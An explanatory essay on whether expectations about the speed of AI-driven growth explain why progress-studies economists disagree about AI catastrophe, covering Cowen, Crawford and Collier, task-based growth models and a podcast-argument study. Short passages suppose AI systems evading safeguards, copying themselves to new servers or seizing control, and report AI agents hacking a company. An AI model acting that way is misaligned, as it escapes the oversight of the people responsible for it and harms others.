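# Do beliefs about the speed of AI-driven growth explain why progress economists disagree about AI catastrophe?

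## The dispute, the people and what "speed" means

Progress studies is a loose intellectual movement of economists, writers and technology founders who want to know why living standards rose so steeply over the past two centuries, and how to make them rise faster. It got its name in July 2019, when Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, and Patrick Collison, the chief executive of the payments company Stripe, called in The Atlantic for "a new science of progress". By progress they meant a combination of economic, technological, scientific, cultural and organizational advancement. They complained that no broad movement existed to understand it or speed it up (extracted in Marginal Revolution's *We need a new science of progress*, 2019). They also asked the new field for policies that would improve "our ability to generate useful progress" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front's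 *What is Progress Studies?*, 2019).

The worry behind the call was older. In his 2011 book *The Great Stagnation*, Cowen had argued that the United States was stuck on a "technological plateau", and Baskin, in *Progress Studies*, presents the new discipline as Cowen's response to his own diagnosis. In the standard story, as the blogger Scott Alexander tells it in Astral Codex Ten's *Notes From The Progress Studies Conference*, productivity grew fast for much of the early 20th century and slowed around 1970 for reasons nobody quite knows, and people would now be about twice as rich if the earlier pace had continued. The Congressional Budget Office and the Federal Reserve both lowered their forecasts of productivity growth, and Cowen, in the 2019 paper *Is the rate of scientific progress slowing down?*, took this as official recognition that the complaint might have merit. So people in the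 movement saw modern AI as a possible solution to the problem that had brought them together. Cowen has written, in Marginal Revolution's *The economic impact of AI*, that nothing else on the horizon is likely to boost growth more.

Membership in the progress movement is a bit vague, and the members seem to like it that way. Jason Crawford, a former software engineer who founded The Roots of Progress and became the movement's main organizer, includes libertarian advocates of growth, left-leaning "supply-side progressives", right-leaning champions of American dynamism, campaigners for more housing and reformers of scientific funding. He writes in his exchange with the magazine editor Clara Collier (Collier and Crawford, in *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!*) that they all believe science, technology and economic growth are good and that there should be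 more of them. The progress economists in the dispute over AI are the members of this movement who are economists or argue from economics, and who treat faster technological and economic progress as a central goal. Academic growth theorists also matter, whether or not they would accept the label, because everyone in the dispute uses their models.

These people disagree about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. They tend to take the danger seriously if they expect explosive growth or very rapid gains in what AI can do, and to discount it if they expect AI to spread slowly and add modestly to growth. At the movement's first conference, in 2024, Alexander expected to meet people who wanted AI as fast as possible, but most of those he talked to worried about safety (he admits he may have drifted towards such people). Most of them still supported AI, somewhat awkwardly, out of what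 he calls a "generic loyalty to Progress".

Beliefs about speed may explain the pattern, because people who foresee a slow change see plenty of time to notice problems and fix them, while people who foresee a fast one do not. Alternatively, the two sides may want different things or be different sorts of people. Crawford leans towards this second explanation. He compares his movement with effective altruism, whose members try to work out, often in numbers, how to do the most good, and many of whom worry about AI. He says effective altruists look at a new technology and see what could go wrong, while progress people see what could go right, and he suspects a difference in temperament that argument can hardly change. Collier is less ready to give up on argument. She answers that if someone thinks the case against AI doom is overwhelming, the two sides are back to disagreeing about particular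 empirical claims.

### Three kinds of speed

"Fast AI" can mean at least three things, and a good deal of the quarrel comes from people sliding between them.

1. Capability speed is how fast AI systems become able to do new tasks.
2. Diffusion is the spread of a technology into actual use by firms, governments and households.
3. Growth speed is how fast total economic output, or GDP, rises, in percent a year.

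An example from Cowen (2025) shows how AI capability and adoption could advance quickly while economic growth does not. Suppose AI multiplies the number of good ideas for new drugs by ten. That would be a leap in capability, and drug companies might even adopt the tool quickly. But as *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* points out, the regulator still has to approve the drugs, and the rate of approval limits how many reach patients until the regulator gets faster. Patients would get few extra medicines that year, and GDP would barely move. Diffusion also takes time. On Cowen's reading of the historical literature, electricity took up to forty years to spread, though he thinks AI will go faster. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's economic and social effects to unfold over a similar timescale of decades, according to the summary of their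 work in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*.

A person can expect the first kind of speed to be high and the other two low, as Cowen does. When OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025, he wrote in Marginal Revolution's *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025) that he thought it was AGI (artificial general intelligence), a system with broadly human-level abilities. In the same post he called AGI "not much of a social event per se", since people will need a long time to learn to use it properly. He had explained this combination of views a few months earlier to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He trusts the AI experts on what AI will be able to do, and thinks most economists are asleep on that question. But he thinks the AI people are "basically totally wrong" about how fast the technology will spread, and there he trusts the scholars who study how technologies spread.

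More recently, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) wrote in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* that the explosion in capabilities predicted by technologists is already happening and will continue. But they also called growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years. This differs from the old scepticism, which expected AI to add little to growth because its capabilities would fall short.

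### How fast is fast growth?

Growth rates are easier to grasp as doubling times. An economy that grows at an annual rate *g* doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. For small rates, this is about 70 divided by the percentage growth rate.

The reference point is the growth of American output per person, which has been remarkably steady at about 2% a year for 150 years, as Charles Jones (2026) notes in *AI与我们的经济未来*. This is the Chinese translation of an article he wrote as a Stanford growth theorist, before going on leave to work for the AI company Anthropic. Cowen guesses that AI will add at most half a percentage point to annual growth. Moll and Imas think 4–5% is a reasonable baseline. The highest forecasts they cite come from people close to the industry: 10–15% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and 30% or more from the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner.

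| Growth a year | Years for output to double | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 116 | Britain, 1760–1780 |
| 2% | 35 | United States, long-run average per person |
| 2.5% | 28 | Top of Cowen's guess for the US with AI |
| 4–5% | 14–18 | Moll and Imas's baseline |
| 10% | 7 | Bottom of Amodei's range |
| 15% | 5 | Top of Amodei's range |
| 30% | under 3 | Aschenbrenner |

Small differences in growth rates compound into large differences in income. Cowen starts from an American income of about $80,000 a head, which after 50 years grows to about $215,000 at 2% a year and about $275,000 at 2.5%. The same calculation at 15% gives roughly $87 million. This suggests that the people in this dispute are imagining very different futures, and perhaps also that anyone who projects 15% growth for 50 years should ask what would stop it.

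"Slow" is relative. Even Cowen's cautious forecast would match Britain's best stretch of the Industrial Revolution, from 1831 to 1873, when growth averaged about 2.4% a year on his figures. The definition of "explosive" also varies. It usually means about ten times the recent 2%, and Patel set the bar at "20% plus" when he put the question to Cowen, but Moll and Imas are arguing against anything above 10%. Someone who expects 12% a year would therefore disagree with Moll and Imas but still not expect explosive growth as Patel uses the term.

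### The barber problem

The most common reason for expecting machines to improve quickly while the economy grows slowly is economist William Baumol's "cost disease". A barber gives about as many haircuts a day as a century ago, while a factory worker makes far more goods. Barbershops must still pay enough to keep their barbers from leaving for factories, so haircuts get more expensive. The same happens in nursing, teaching and much of government. As these slow sectors take up a larger share of spending, they pull overall growth down towards their own rate, because overall growth is an average of each sector's growth weighted by spending.

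The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* describes a toy economy with two trades, writing think-pieces and constructing buildings. AI makes only the writing faster, by a factor of 100, and the economy may do no more than double. In the extreme case, people insist on having the two products in fixed proportion. If each trade starts with half the workers, nearly all the writers then move to construction, and the output of both trades rises about 1.98 times. Even if AI made writing a million times faster, output would still not quite double.

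Patel raised the natural objection that Baumol's argument depends on a shortage of workers, and AI might supply a thousand extra workers to a barbershop as readily as to a software firm. Cowen replied that barbers are only one example of a wider problem. Once intelligence is plentiful, he argued, whatever is still scarce, such as energy, permits or voters' patience, will limit output instead. His reply holds only if those things stay scarce, and Patel did not look persuaded.

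It may also be hard to infer from a growth forecast how powerful the AI in it is, and this difficulty bears more directly on catastrophe. Coey (2025) observes that cost disease can keep total growth flat while AI transforms broad sectors of the economy and living standards rise a great deal. He thinks the important question is how much AI changes productivity in each sector, and that whether the total stagnates is mostly a distraction. If he is right, a forecast of 2.5% growth is compatible with AI that is only a mildly useful office tool, and also with AI that outthinks every living scientist but is held up by planning permission.

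### What counts as a catastrophe

In this dispute, an AI catastrophe means human extinction, or a collapse or permanent loss of human control on a comparable scale, caused by AI or by people using it. Mass unemployment, a stock-market crash and deeper inequality fall outside the definition. Collier complains that "p(doom)", the popular shorthand for someone's estimate of the probability of catastrophe, blurs different outcomes. She has sat through conversations in which one person meant extinction and the other meant humans living on in a pleasant nature reserve run by AI.

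In Platypus Economics' *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?*, an economist describes two ways AI could cause disaster. AI systems could evade the safeguards meant to limit what they do, or malicious people could use AI to do harm they could not otherwise do, such as designing a dangerous pathogen. He ties the danger to the same powerful AI that could cause extremely rapid growth, which is one reason forecasts of rapid growth and catastrophe often appear together.

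For misuse such as making a pathogen, capability speed seems to matter a great deal and growth speed hardly at all. Someone who wants help with a pathogen needs a capable system and a laboratory, and does not have to wait for hospitals, universities and ministries to reorganize around AI. Loss of control is less clear. An AI system that already runs power grids and supply chains could seize more than one in a research lab, so slow diffusion might provide some protection. How much it provides depends on whether a very capable system could spread without anyone's permission.

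### What each explanation predicts

The chance of an AI catastrophe by a given date is the chance that very capable AI exists by then, multiplied by the conditional risk, which is the probability of catastrophe given that such AI exists. Suppose two people both put the conditional risk at 10%, but one thinks very capable AI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2040 and the other thinks it has a 10% chance. Their estimates of catastrophe by 2040 are then 8% and 1%, even if they agree on all values and on how AI behaves. Speed can also raise the conditional risk, if faster arrival leaves less time to test and fix the AI.

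If beliefs about speed explain the disagreement, people who agree about speed should roughly agree about risk, and people who revise their view of one should revise their view of the other in the same direction. If values explain it, people who agree about speed should still disagree about risk, and someone who comes to expect faster AI should mostly stay as calm or as worried as before.

Any explanation based on speed has to distinguish between the speed of AI capabilities, diffusion and growth. Cowen accepts roughly what the AI experts tell him about capabilities, so if fast capability progress were what made people worry, he should worry about as much as those experts do. Slow expectations can explain his low concern only if they are expectations about diffusion or growth. Moll and Imas's combination of views also makes it hard to treat low growth forecasts as a sign of doubt about AI.

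Strictly speaking, a person's values don't change how likely they think a catastrophe is. Crawford says he is neither a utilitarian nor an altruist and wants to live in a world of progress and enjoy it, while Collier is close to being a utilitarian. They could both put the risk at 5% and still disagree about how much progress to give up to lower it. Values in this sense should mainly affect what people want done. Temperament could also affect the probabilities, since a hopeful person may find the frightening arguments less convincing. The people Alexander met at the conference were both worried about AI and supportive of it, which suggests that being worried about the danger doesn't necessarily lead someone to oppose AI.

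If people agree about how fast AI will improve but still disagree about catastrophe, that would not prove that values caused the disagreement. They could also disagree on another question of fact, such as whether engineers will be able to control AI. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, the writer Yglesias (2026) reduces the worried position to two claims, that AI capabilities will accelerate in a transformative way and that this carries a nontrivial chance of human extinction. He notes that the most optimistic people in the industry completely agree with the first claim, so beliefs about capability speed can't explain why they disagree with the worriers.

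## The reasons the authors give: speed, uncertainty and values

People's own accounts of why they believe something are a reasonable place to start, though they can be wrong. Tyler Cowen is the most useful author here because he has written at length about both why he expects AI to change the economy slowly and why he doesn't expect it to kill everyone. If he is calm about catastrophe because he expects slow growth, he should at some point give slow growth as a reason.

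### Why Cowen expects a slow take-off

Cowen's February 2025 list begins with Baumol's cost disease, the tendency of sectors with slow productivity growth to take up a growing share of the economy. He says that much of American output comes from inefficient organizations that the government owns or subsidizes, and he doubts that they will adopt AI quickly or use it well. He told someone in AI that sitting in on a Faculty Senate meeting would convince them. He expects the cost disease to get worse as AI improves.

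His next reason is human bottlenecks. Drug approval is the main example, but slow adopters, employees who hate AI and energy shortages would have the same effect even without a regulator.

The O-ring argument is a stronger form of the same idea. Economists named it after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, and it applies to work in which one bad step ruins the rest. Suppose a job has ten steps and people get each of them right 90% of the time. They get the whole job right about 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). If AI does nine of the steps perfectly and a person still does the tenth, the success rate rises to 90%, but a smarter AI can't raise it further. Cowen gives the example of a basketball team whose opponents keep taking open shots against its worst defender, and he expects humans to be the worst defender soon. He adds that people with higher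 IQs earn only modestly more, which suggests to him that extra intelligence doesn't raise productivity dramatically.

In the ten-step job, though, output rises more than two-and-a-half-fold before it stops growing. So the O-ring argument implies a limit on output, but Cowen needs other reasons to think that the limit is low or that the economy will take decades to reach it.

Cowen gives several reasons for doubting forecasts of very rapid growth. Earlier technologies such as electricity took a long time to spread. Growth has also been smooth. North America has changed beyond recognition since 1600, yet its growth rate was far from 2% in remarkably few years. Cowen admits that he can't model this satisfactorily, and he argues that anyone who hasn't explained it shouldn't be too confident in a forecast far from 2%. He also distrusts the standard growth models here, because AI is only partly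 like having more workers, more capital or better methods. He compares it to a Star Trek technology falling into the backyard, which people then have to work out how to combine with everything else they do. He also notes that market prices show no sign of a very rapid transformation.

His estimate is half a percentage point of extra growth a year, which he calls "very much a guess". It has hardly changed. In an August 2023 column that he excerpted in Marginal Revolution, he put it at a quarter to half a point. He argued that the development of Korea, China and India had already brought a huge amount of human intelligence into the world economy, yet American growth was still lower than in the 1960s. New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) describes a keynote he gave in New York in May 2026, in which human bottlenecks limit growth to about 2.5%.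 AI models improved a great deal between those dates, but on his view better models run into the same obstacles, so only growth figures could count against the forecast, not an advance in AI by itself.

The last item on Cowen's list matters most for the dispute over catastrophe. He writes that none of these views comes from pessimism about what AI models can do. So he gives no reason in the list to discount dangers that come directly from those capabilities, though he doesn't claim to give one and doesn't discuss catastrophe there.

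He even leaves some room for it by exempting from the O-ring argument certain specialized calculations in which the machine doesn't need to collaborate with humans. An AI that searches for weaknesses in computer networks, or copies itself to new servers, seems to fall under this exemption. But the O-ring argument is somewhat reassuring about a person making a pathogen with AI's help, because laboratory work has many steps and humans do most of them.

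### His case against alarm

Cowen's main statement on catastrophe predates the list and starts from nearly the opposite premise. In Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), he writes that almost all of his readers have lived in a bubble, with American dominance abroad and no truly radical technological change, and that AI is about to end the technological calm. He compares AI to the printing press, which helped bring about science and industry and which he also links to the Wars of Religion and the writings of Lenin and Hitler. He argues that nobody can foresee where AI will lead, just as nobody foresaw those effects of the press. He therefore recommends "radical agnosticism", under which every specific scenario, including extinction, is pretty unlikely.

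He also distrusts the reasoning that leads people to worry. He thinks that the longer people reason about AI from a blank slate, the more pessimistic they become, because destruction is easier to describe than a coherent future. This is a fair warning about long chains of speculation, but it has less force against those arguments for worry that are short.

Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that complete uncertainty is no reason to expect safety. Many different scenarios could end in extinction. If there are a hundred possible futures, each with a 1% chance, and ten of them end in disaster, the risk of disaster is 10% even though each future is unlikely. Cowen needs some reason to think that few of the unforeseeable futures are bad. His reason seems to be that people were right, on the whole, to go ahead with fire and the printing press.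 But that is an ordinary prediction from past cases, and someone radically agnostic about the future isn't really entitled to make one.

His argument about what to do is stronger. He says the long calm will end with or without AI, so nobody can choose to stay in it, and the sensible question is whether people gain anything from the disruption. He thinks that if America waits, it may get a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem, and he sees no prospect of international cooperation. He also asks what kind of civilization turns away from more intelligence. A person could accept all of this and still put the chance of catastrophe at 10%.

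He never mentions growth rates or slow adoption in the essay. They wouldn't help his argument much, since in his own account of history enormous upheavals came with growth of about 2% a year. The religious wars he mentions took place in economies that barely grew.

Eight months later, when OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, Cowen added in *Sam Altman's exit* that AI is more likely to lower total existential risk than to raise it. Humanity already faces supervolcanoes, asteroids and nuclear war, and better science could reduce those dangers. AI may help terrorists create a bioweapon, but it may also help find defences and cures. He was optimistic that engineers could align AI with human interests, though he put more weight on his objections to how pessimists frame the problem. They ask for a probability of doom, but Cowen thinks nobody is going to stop AI, so he would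 rather ask what to do, and his answer is to make it safer. Cowen (2023) praised the best pessimists for working on this, and he has funded some alignment work through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures.

Cowen's belief in slow diffusion weakens this argument. If drug approval and slow institutions delay the benefits of AI, they also delay the vaccines and other defences that should lower the total risk, while doing little to delay an attacker. Someone who shared both Cowen's optimism about capabilities and his pessimism about institutions could reasonably worry more than someone who expected AI to speed up everything at once.

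Cowen also complains that people worried about AI catastrophe haven't done the science. In the 2023 column he wrote that they lack an extensive body of peer-reviewed research of the kind that exists for climate change, and that in another context people might call this pseudo-science. That spring he had answered a paper on whether natural selection favours AIs over humans with a post whose title ended "Model this!", according to New Savanna's *Can we make sense of AI Doom?* (2023). In a comment that became Marginal Revolution's *From the comments, on AI safety* (2023), Richard Ngo, who then worked on governance at OpenAI, agreed that alignment researchers had been remiss about writing formal papers and said he knew of only one peer-reviewed paper that made the case for AI risk. But he doubted that a formal model would help much. He wanted to show that AI seeking power against human wishes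 is a credible scientific hypothesis, and he thought most people who found it credible would agree that it needed further investigation.

Other critics asked whether Cowen had heard of existing models, such as the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" and Tom Davidson's model of take-off speeds. Those models estimate when very capable AI will arrive and how quickly. They don't estimate whether it will be dangerous, so the critics had answered a question about risk with estimates of speed.

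One can object that Cowen applies his standard unevenly. His own growth forecast is a guess, and he thinks that growth models can't give reliable answers about AI. He would probably say that the burden of proof lies with people who want to stop a major technology. The show's summary of his position, which Cowen (2023) passed on in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, is that people worried about AI are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state for the sake of an uncertain risk. That value judgment affects how much evidence he wants before accepting a restriction.

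Cowen later told Baskin that he had never been convinced that AI "will rise up and destroy the world", a remark that gave The Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen* its headline. In September 2026 Yglesias reported that Cowen was challenging people worried about AI to make predictions that someone could invest in. That autumn Shapira, in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, was still objecting to Cowen's question about why they don't short the market. Market prices are the only evidence that Cowen uses against both rapid growth and doom. In these texts, he never uses slow growth itself as a reason to expect safety.

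Other progress writers come closer to linking the speed of growth to the risk of catastrophe. In February 2026, a viral essay on AI and the resignation of an Anthropic safety researcher alarmed many people. *AI anxiety*, published in Faster, Please, responded mostly with economics. It argued that fewer than one in five American business establishments use AI, that households may take higher productivity as extra leisure, and that cost disease will hold down overall growth. These are good reasons to doubt that everything is about to change for office workers, but slow diffusion is a weaker answer to the researcher's warning of a world in peril.

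### Crawford looks for the crux

Jason Crawford tried to find the source of the disagreement before the current AI boom. In a 2021 post, *Help me find the crux between EA/XR and Progress Studies* (EA is effective altruism and XR is existential risk), he pictured humanity in a car on a highway. Both sides think the trip is good and that going faster would be better as long as nobody crashes. People who worry about existential risk want better steering before the car speeds up. Progress people think the car is already slowing down, and they care more about the accelerator.

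Crawford then asked the worriers whether they would accept any sacrifice, however great, to reduce existential risk, and whether they consider new technology good or bad by default. He also asked what moral and social progress would look like in practice, and what they make of the many people who don't appreciate progress or actively oppose it. He didn't ask how soon AI would arrive or how fast it would improve.

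He asked about cost because he suspected that the worriers multiply a tiny probability by an astronomical number of future lives and so justify anything. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. He wrote that if the worriers weigh costs against benefits in the ordinary way, the dispute is about the estimates.

One person who replied thought that the two sides value the future differently. In this person's view, progress people treat the highway as a road trip, on which they want to see a lot in limited time, while many effective altruists treat it as a move to a new home, where getting there at all matters far more than getting there early. Another argued that, given the level of risk, work on AI and biological dangers would do more than the same effort spent on the progress agenda, even for people alive today. With about eight billion people alive, reducing the risk of extinction by one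 percentage point would save 80 million lives in expectation. If the risks are anything like that large, people don't have to care about distant generations to take them seriously, so the difference in values looks less decisive and the argument is over whether the risks are that large.

Crawford later settled on a different crux, concluding in *Wizards and prophets of AI* that "the deepest crux here is epistemological". He posted this draft for comment and then decided not to publish it. The people he calls prophets reason that the superior intelligence is always in control, so people will lose control once AI is more intelligent than they are. Crawford says the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky sees this as similar to calculating the path of an asteroid. The wizards, including Crawford, think AI involves too many unknowns to support any probability, a situation economists call Knightian uncertainty.

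Several of Crawford's own doubts, however, are factual claims. He doesn't believe intelligence approaches omnipotence as it grows. He says Western empires won through technology and wealth that had compounded over time, and a new AI wouldn't start with that advantage. Even geniuses, he adds, generally don't succeed at everything on the first try. He also thinks AI seems to be arriving in a "slow takeoff", which gives people time to talk and worry about it and to learn from mistakes.

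A commenter asked Crawford what evidence would convince him of the danger. He named a dramatic acceleration of technology and smaller-scale misbehaviour by AI, such as a financial fraud or a cyberattack. So his estimate of the risk depends partly on speed and partly on how AI behaves.

Crawford meant the speed of technology and didn't mention GDP. OpenAI's agents have since hacked the AI company Hugging Face, an episode Shapira covers, so by Crawford's own test his estimate should have gone up.

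In their 2024 dialogue, Collier and Crawford disagree about how far to trust models. Crawford says that effective altruists will accept a model's conclusion even when it contradicts intuition, while progress people are suspicious of such conclusions and often refuse to give a probability of doom. Collier partly agrees. She usually argues against relying too much on models, and she thinks that numbers for doom can create a false sense of rigor. But she doesn't accept that the risk is unknowable, because most of the arguments concern existing technologies and how they might perform over the next few years or decades. She says that refusing to give any estimate amounts to claiming that nobody can tell whether to expect runaway technological change or another few centuries of business as usual. Her objection also applies to Cowen, who is agnostic about doom but willing to estimate AI's effect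 on growth.

They also differ about government, though less than one might expect. Crawford wants models tested thoroughly before release and monitored afterwards. He opposes new agencies whose approval AI systems would need, licences for chips or training runs, and any global system to track them. Collier thinks competent regulators can be good for an industry, as in aviation, but she calls the overregulation of American nuclear power a terrible mistake and can easily imagine her own side repeating it.

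One of their differences is about the speed of progress in general rather than of AI-driven growth. Crawford thinks that effective altruists see progress as almost unstoppable, so their efforts might at best slow it a little. His own side sees it as fragile, because most inventive periods in history were brief and died out. People who fear stagnation see more to lose from a pause, whatever the danger from AI.

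Crawford and Collier are far apart on ethics, but this explains less of their disagreement than it seems to. Crawford thinks people may pursue their own ends and have no duty to make large sacrifices for distant strangers. Collier is close to a utilitarian, but she isn't a longtermist (someone who gives great weight to the very distant future), so concern for trillions of unborn people can't be why she worries more than he does. The influence of values is clearer in the risks Crawford would accept. In his draft on wizards and prophets, he sympathizes with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who might accept up to a 2% chance of existential catastrophe in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions.

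### Cowen's 600 years

Cowen has long argued that economists shouldn't give people's welfare less weight merely because they live later. That view would normally lead someone to make preventing extinction the top priority. But in a talk at Stanford, he said that advanced civilization would probably last only another 600 or 700 years. A reply to Crawford's 2021 post *Help me find the crux between EA/XR and Progress Studies* lists this kind of belief as a possible crux.

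Suppose a policy could cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. If civilization would otherwise last 600 years, the policy saves six years in expectation. If civilization would last a million years, it saves 10,000. Faster growth compares much better with reducing extinction risk on the shorter horizon. An extra half a percentage point of growth a year, Cowen's estimate for AI, would make people about 19 times richer after 600 years. Over much longer periods, growth has to stop, because 2% a year for ten thousand years would multiply output by about 10^86, and the galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms.

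Cowen's 600-year figure is a factual belief, but it leads him to give the distant future little weight, just as indifference to it would. If the danger is constant over time, an expected life of 650 years means a chance of about 14% that civilization ends in any given century. Cowen is therefore not optimistic about existential risk in general, but he sees little reason to single out AI. Crawford disagrees with him about the time horizon and wants civilization to last for millions or billions of years.

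The reasons fall into different kinds, and most of them don't depend on how fast AI moves.

| Reason | Who gives it | Kind | Would faster AI weaken it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can foresee the results of radical technology | Cowen, Crawford | Method | No |
| A case for danger needs models and peer review | Cowen | Method | No |
| Slow take-off leaves time to learn from mistakes | Crawford | Factual belief | Yes |
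| AI will lower other existential risks | Cowen | Factual belief | Only if defences lag behind |
| China will go ahead if America waits | Cowen | Factual belief, plus a preference for American leadership | No |
| Civilization will last 600 or 700 years | Cowen | Factual belief that works like a value | No |
| Safety rules would give the state too much power | Cowen, Crawford | Value, plus a prediction about regulators | Perhaps, if the danger became obvious |
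| People may pursue their own ends | Crawford | Value | No |
| New technology is exciting | Crawford | Temperament | No |

### Counting premises on a podcast

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the sources of disagreement in a larger sample than these two writers. The paper, first posted in December 2025 and revised in September 2026, uses 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. The podcast is a long-form interview show popular with AI researchers and technology founders.

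Two language models broke each guest's statements about AI into conclusions and the premises behind them, and a third model made the final decision. The models labelled each premise as a claim about present or past facts, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value judgement. They also added premises that the argument needed but the speaker hadn't stated.

On existential risk, this produced 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions. The researchers paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker. The models classified 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs as real contradictions and identified the clashing premises in each of these. A clash counted as a "root" if it would remain after any other clash was settled. The researchers then compared the kinds of root disagreement with the kinds of premise the speakers used.

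| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present or past facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Causes and forecasts account for about two-thirds of the root disagreements. Values account for about a ninth, less than their share of the premises, and definitions make up the rest. This counts against the idea that the two sides simply want different things, but it doesn't establish that speed divides them, because only some forecasts are about speed. The most common optimistic argument, made by ten speakers, is that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. Others argue that AI lacks the drives that would make it harmful, because it is designed by people and didn't evolve. The most common pessimistic argument is that a superintelligence would pursue goals with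 no place for humans. Another set of pessimistic arguments is that technology will outpace human oversight.

Speakers left 42.5% of their value judgements unstated, so the method could miss disagreements over values if the models filled in those judgements poorly. However, Koçak and colleagues point out that the same method found many more clashes over values in the debate about AI companions, where such clashes made up a third of all disagreements. Two human reviewers also accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, though they did not check the later sorting of disagreements.

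The values category is somewhat mixed. In the few cases the researchers had to classify by hand, it includes disputes about whether evidence, probabilities or methods are good grounds for belief. They acknowledge that their scheme doesn't separate disagreements about the world from disagreements about what justifies a belief, but Crawford considers this distinction the deepest, and Cowen's demand for models is also about what justifies a belief.

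Guests on one podcast aren't a cross-section of progress economists, and the reasons they give an interviewer may differ from the ones that motivate them in private. People are also more likely to cite beliefs than values on this topic, because much of the argument is about whether AI is likely to cause a disaster rather than what to give up to prevent one.

Speed does appear as a root of disagreement in one of the pairs. The AI researcher Yann LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, starting with systems as smart as a cat, so that engineers can add guardrails along the way. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy expects systems that keep improving and eventually modify themselves. The models found seven clashes between them and traced four to this disagreement over whether capabilities will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace. That may overstate the role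 of speed. Yampolskiy argues that permanent safety would require enormously complex software to run without a single bug for a hundred years or more, and a slower arrival wouldn't make that easier.

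## Growth models: why economists get both 2% and 20% from the same theory

Most economists who forecast AI's effect on growth don't share Cowen's distrust of growth models, and they tend to use versions of the same one. It treats production as a long list of tasks that people or machines can do. Depending on the inputs, the model projects that American economic growth will stay at about 2% a year for decades or rise above 20%.

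### An economy made of tasks

Suppose that everything the economy makes requires many different tasks, and that an hour of work produces one unit of any of them. Total output depends on how much of each task gets done, and on how easily extra work on one can make up for too little of another. Economists measure that ease with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Their standard formula is

Y = [average of yᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

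where Y is total output and yᵢ is the amount of task *i*.

If σ is close to 0, output roughly equals the amount of whichever task is scarcest. If σ is 0.5, the formula works like the one for a car's average speed. A driver who covers half the distance at 50 kilometres an hour and the other half instantly averages only 100, and output is similarly limited when only one task grows. If σ is 1 or more, an infinite amount of one task is enough to make output infinite.

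The case for putting σ below 1 is fairly good. The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti, in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), use 0.3, the preferred value in a survey of estimates of how easily capital replaces labour, though two recent studies they cite found values between 0.4 and 0.7. They treat such estimates as an upper limit on σ, because firms that replace workers with capital are partly automating new tasks. They also note that a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to information technology has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace everything else, that share should have grown.

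Now suppose that machines make a share *s* of the tasks free and unlimited. Before this happens, a labour force of L does L units of every task, so output is also L. Afterwards, the free tasks drop out of the formula, because with σ below 1 the exponent (σ − 1)/σ is negative, and an infinite number raised to a negative power is zero. The workers who used to do those tasks move to the remaining ones, each of which now gets L/(1 − *s*) units of work. So

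Y = [(1 − *s*) × (L/(1 − *s*))^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1)) = L × (1 − *s*)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Output therefore rises by a factor of (1 − *s*)^(−1/(1 − σ)). All tasks cost the same at the start, so *s* is also those tasks' initial share of total costs. If half of the tasks become free, output doubles when σ is near 0 and quadruples when σ is 0.5.

| Share of tasks that become free | Output multiplies by (σ near 0) | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
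|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 75% | 4 | 7 | 16 |
| 95% | 20 | 72 | 400 |

These gains have two parts. Removing the bottlenecks in the automated tasks multiplies output by (1 − *s*)^(−σ/(1 − σ)), and moving the displaced workers into the remaining tasks multiplies it by another 1/(1 − *s*). Some of the small numbers that economists quote include only the first part. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) relays a calculation by Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19%. The first part gives 19% when σ is 0.2. If the displaced workers also moved, output would rise to about 2.4 times its original level. Jones and Tonetti do a similar calculation in which a third of GDP becomes free and total GDP rises by less than a fifth, but they present it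 as a preliminary exercise, and workers do move in their main model.

The smaller number is probably more accurate for the first few years, since few displaced accountants will retrain as electricians. The larger one seems closer over a generation, although it assumes that people are equally good at every task.

The gain also happens only once, so its effect on the growth rate depends on how long it takes. Spread over 30 years, a doubling adds about 2.3 percentage points of growth a year and a quadrupling about 4.7. Over 10 years, they add about 7 and 15 points. If the economy would otherwise grow at 2%, freeing the same half of its tasks gives total growth of 4.4% in the slowest of these cases, roughly Moll and Imas's baseline, and 17% in the fastest, above the top of Amodei's range. So someone who knows how much of the economy AI will eventually automate still can't say how fast the economy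 will grow.

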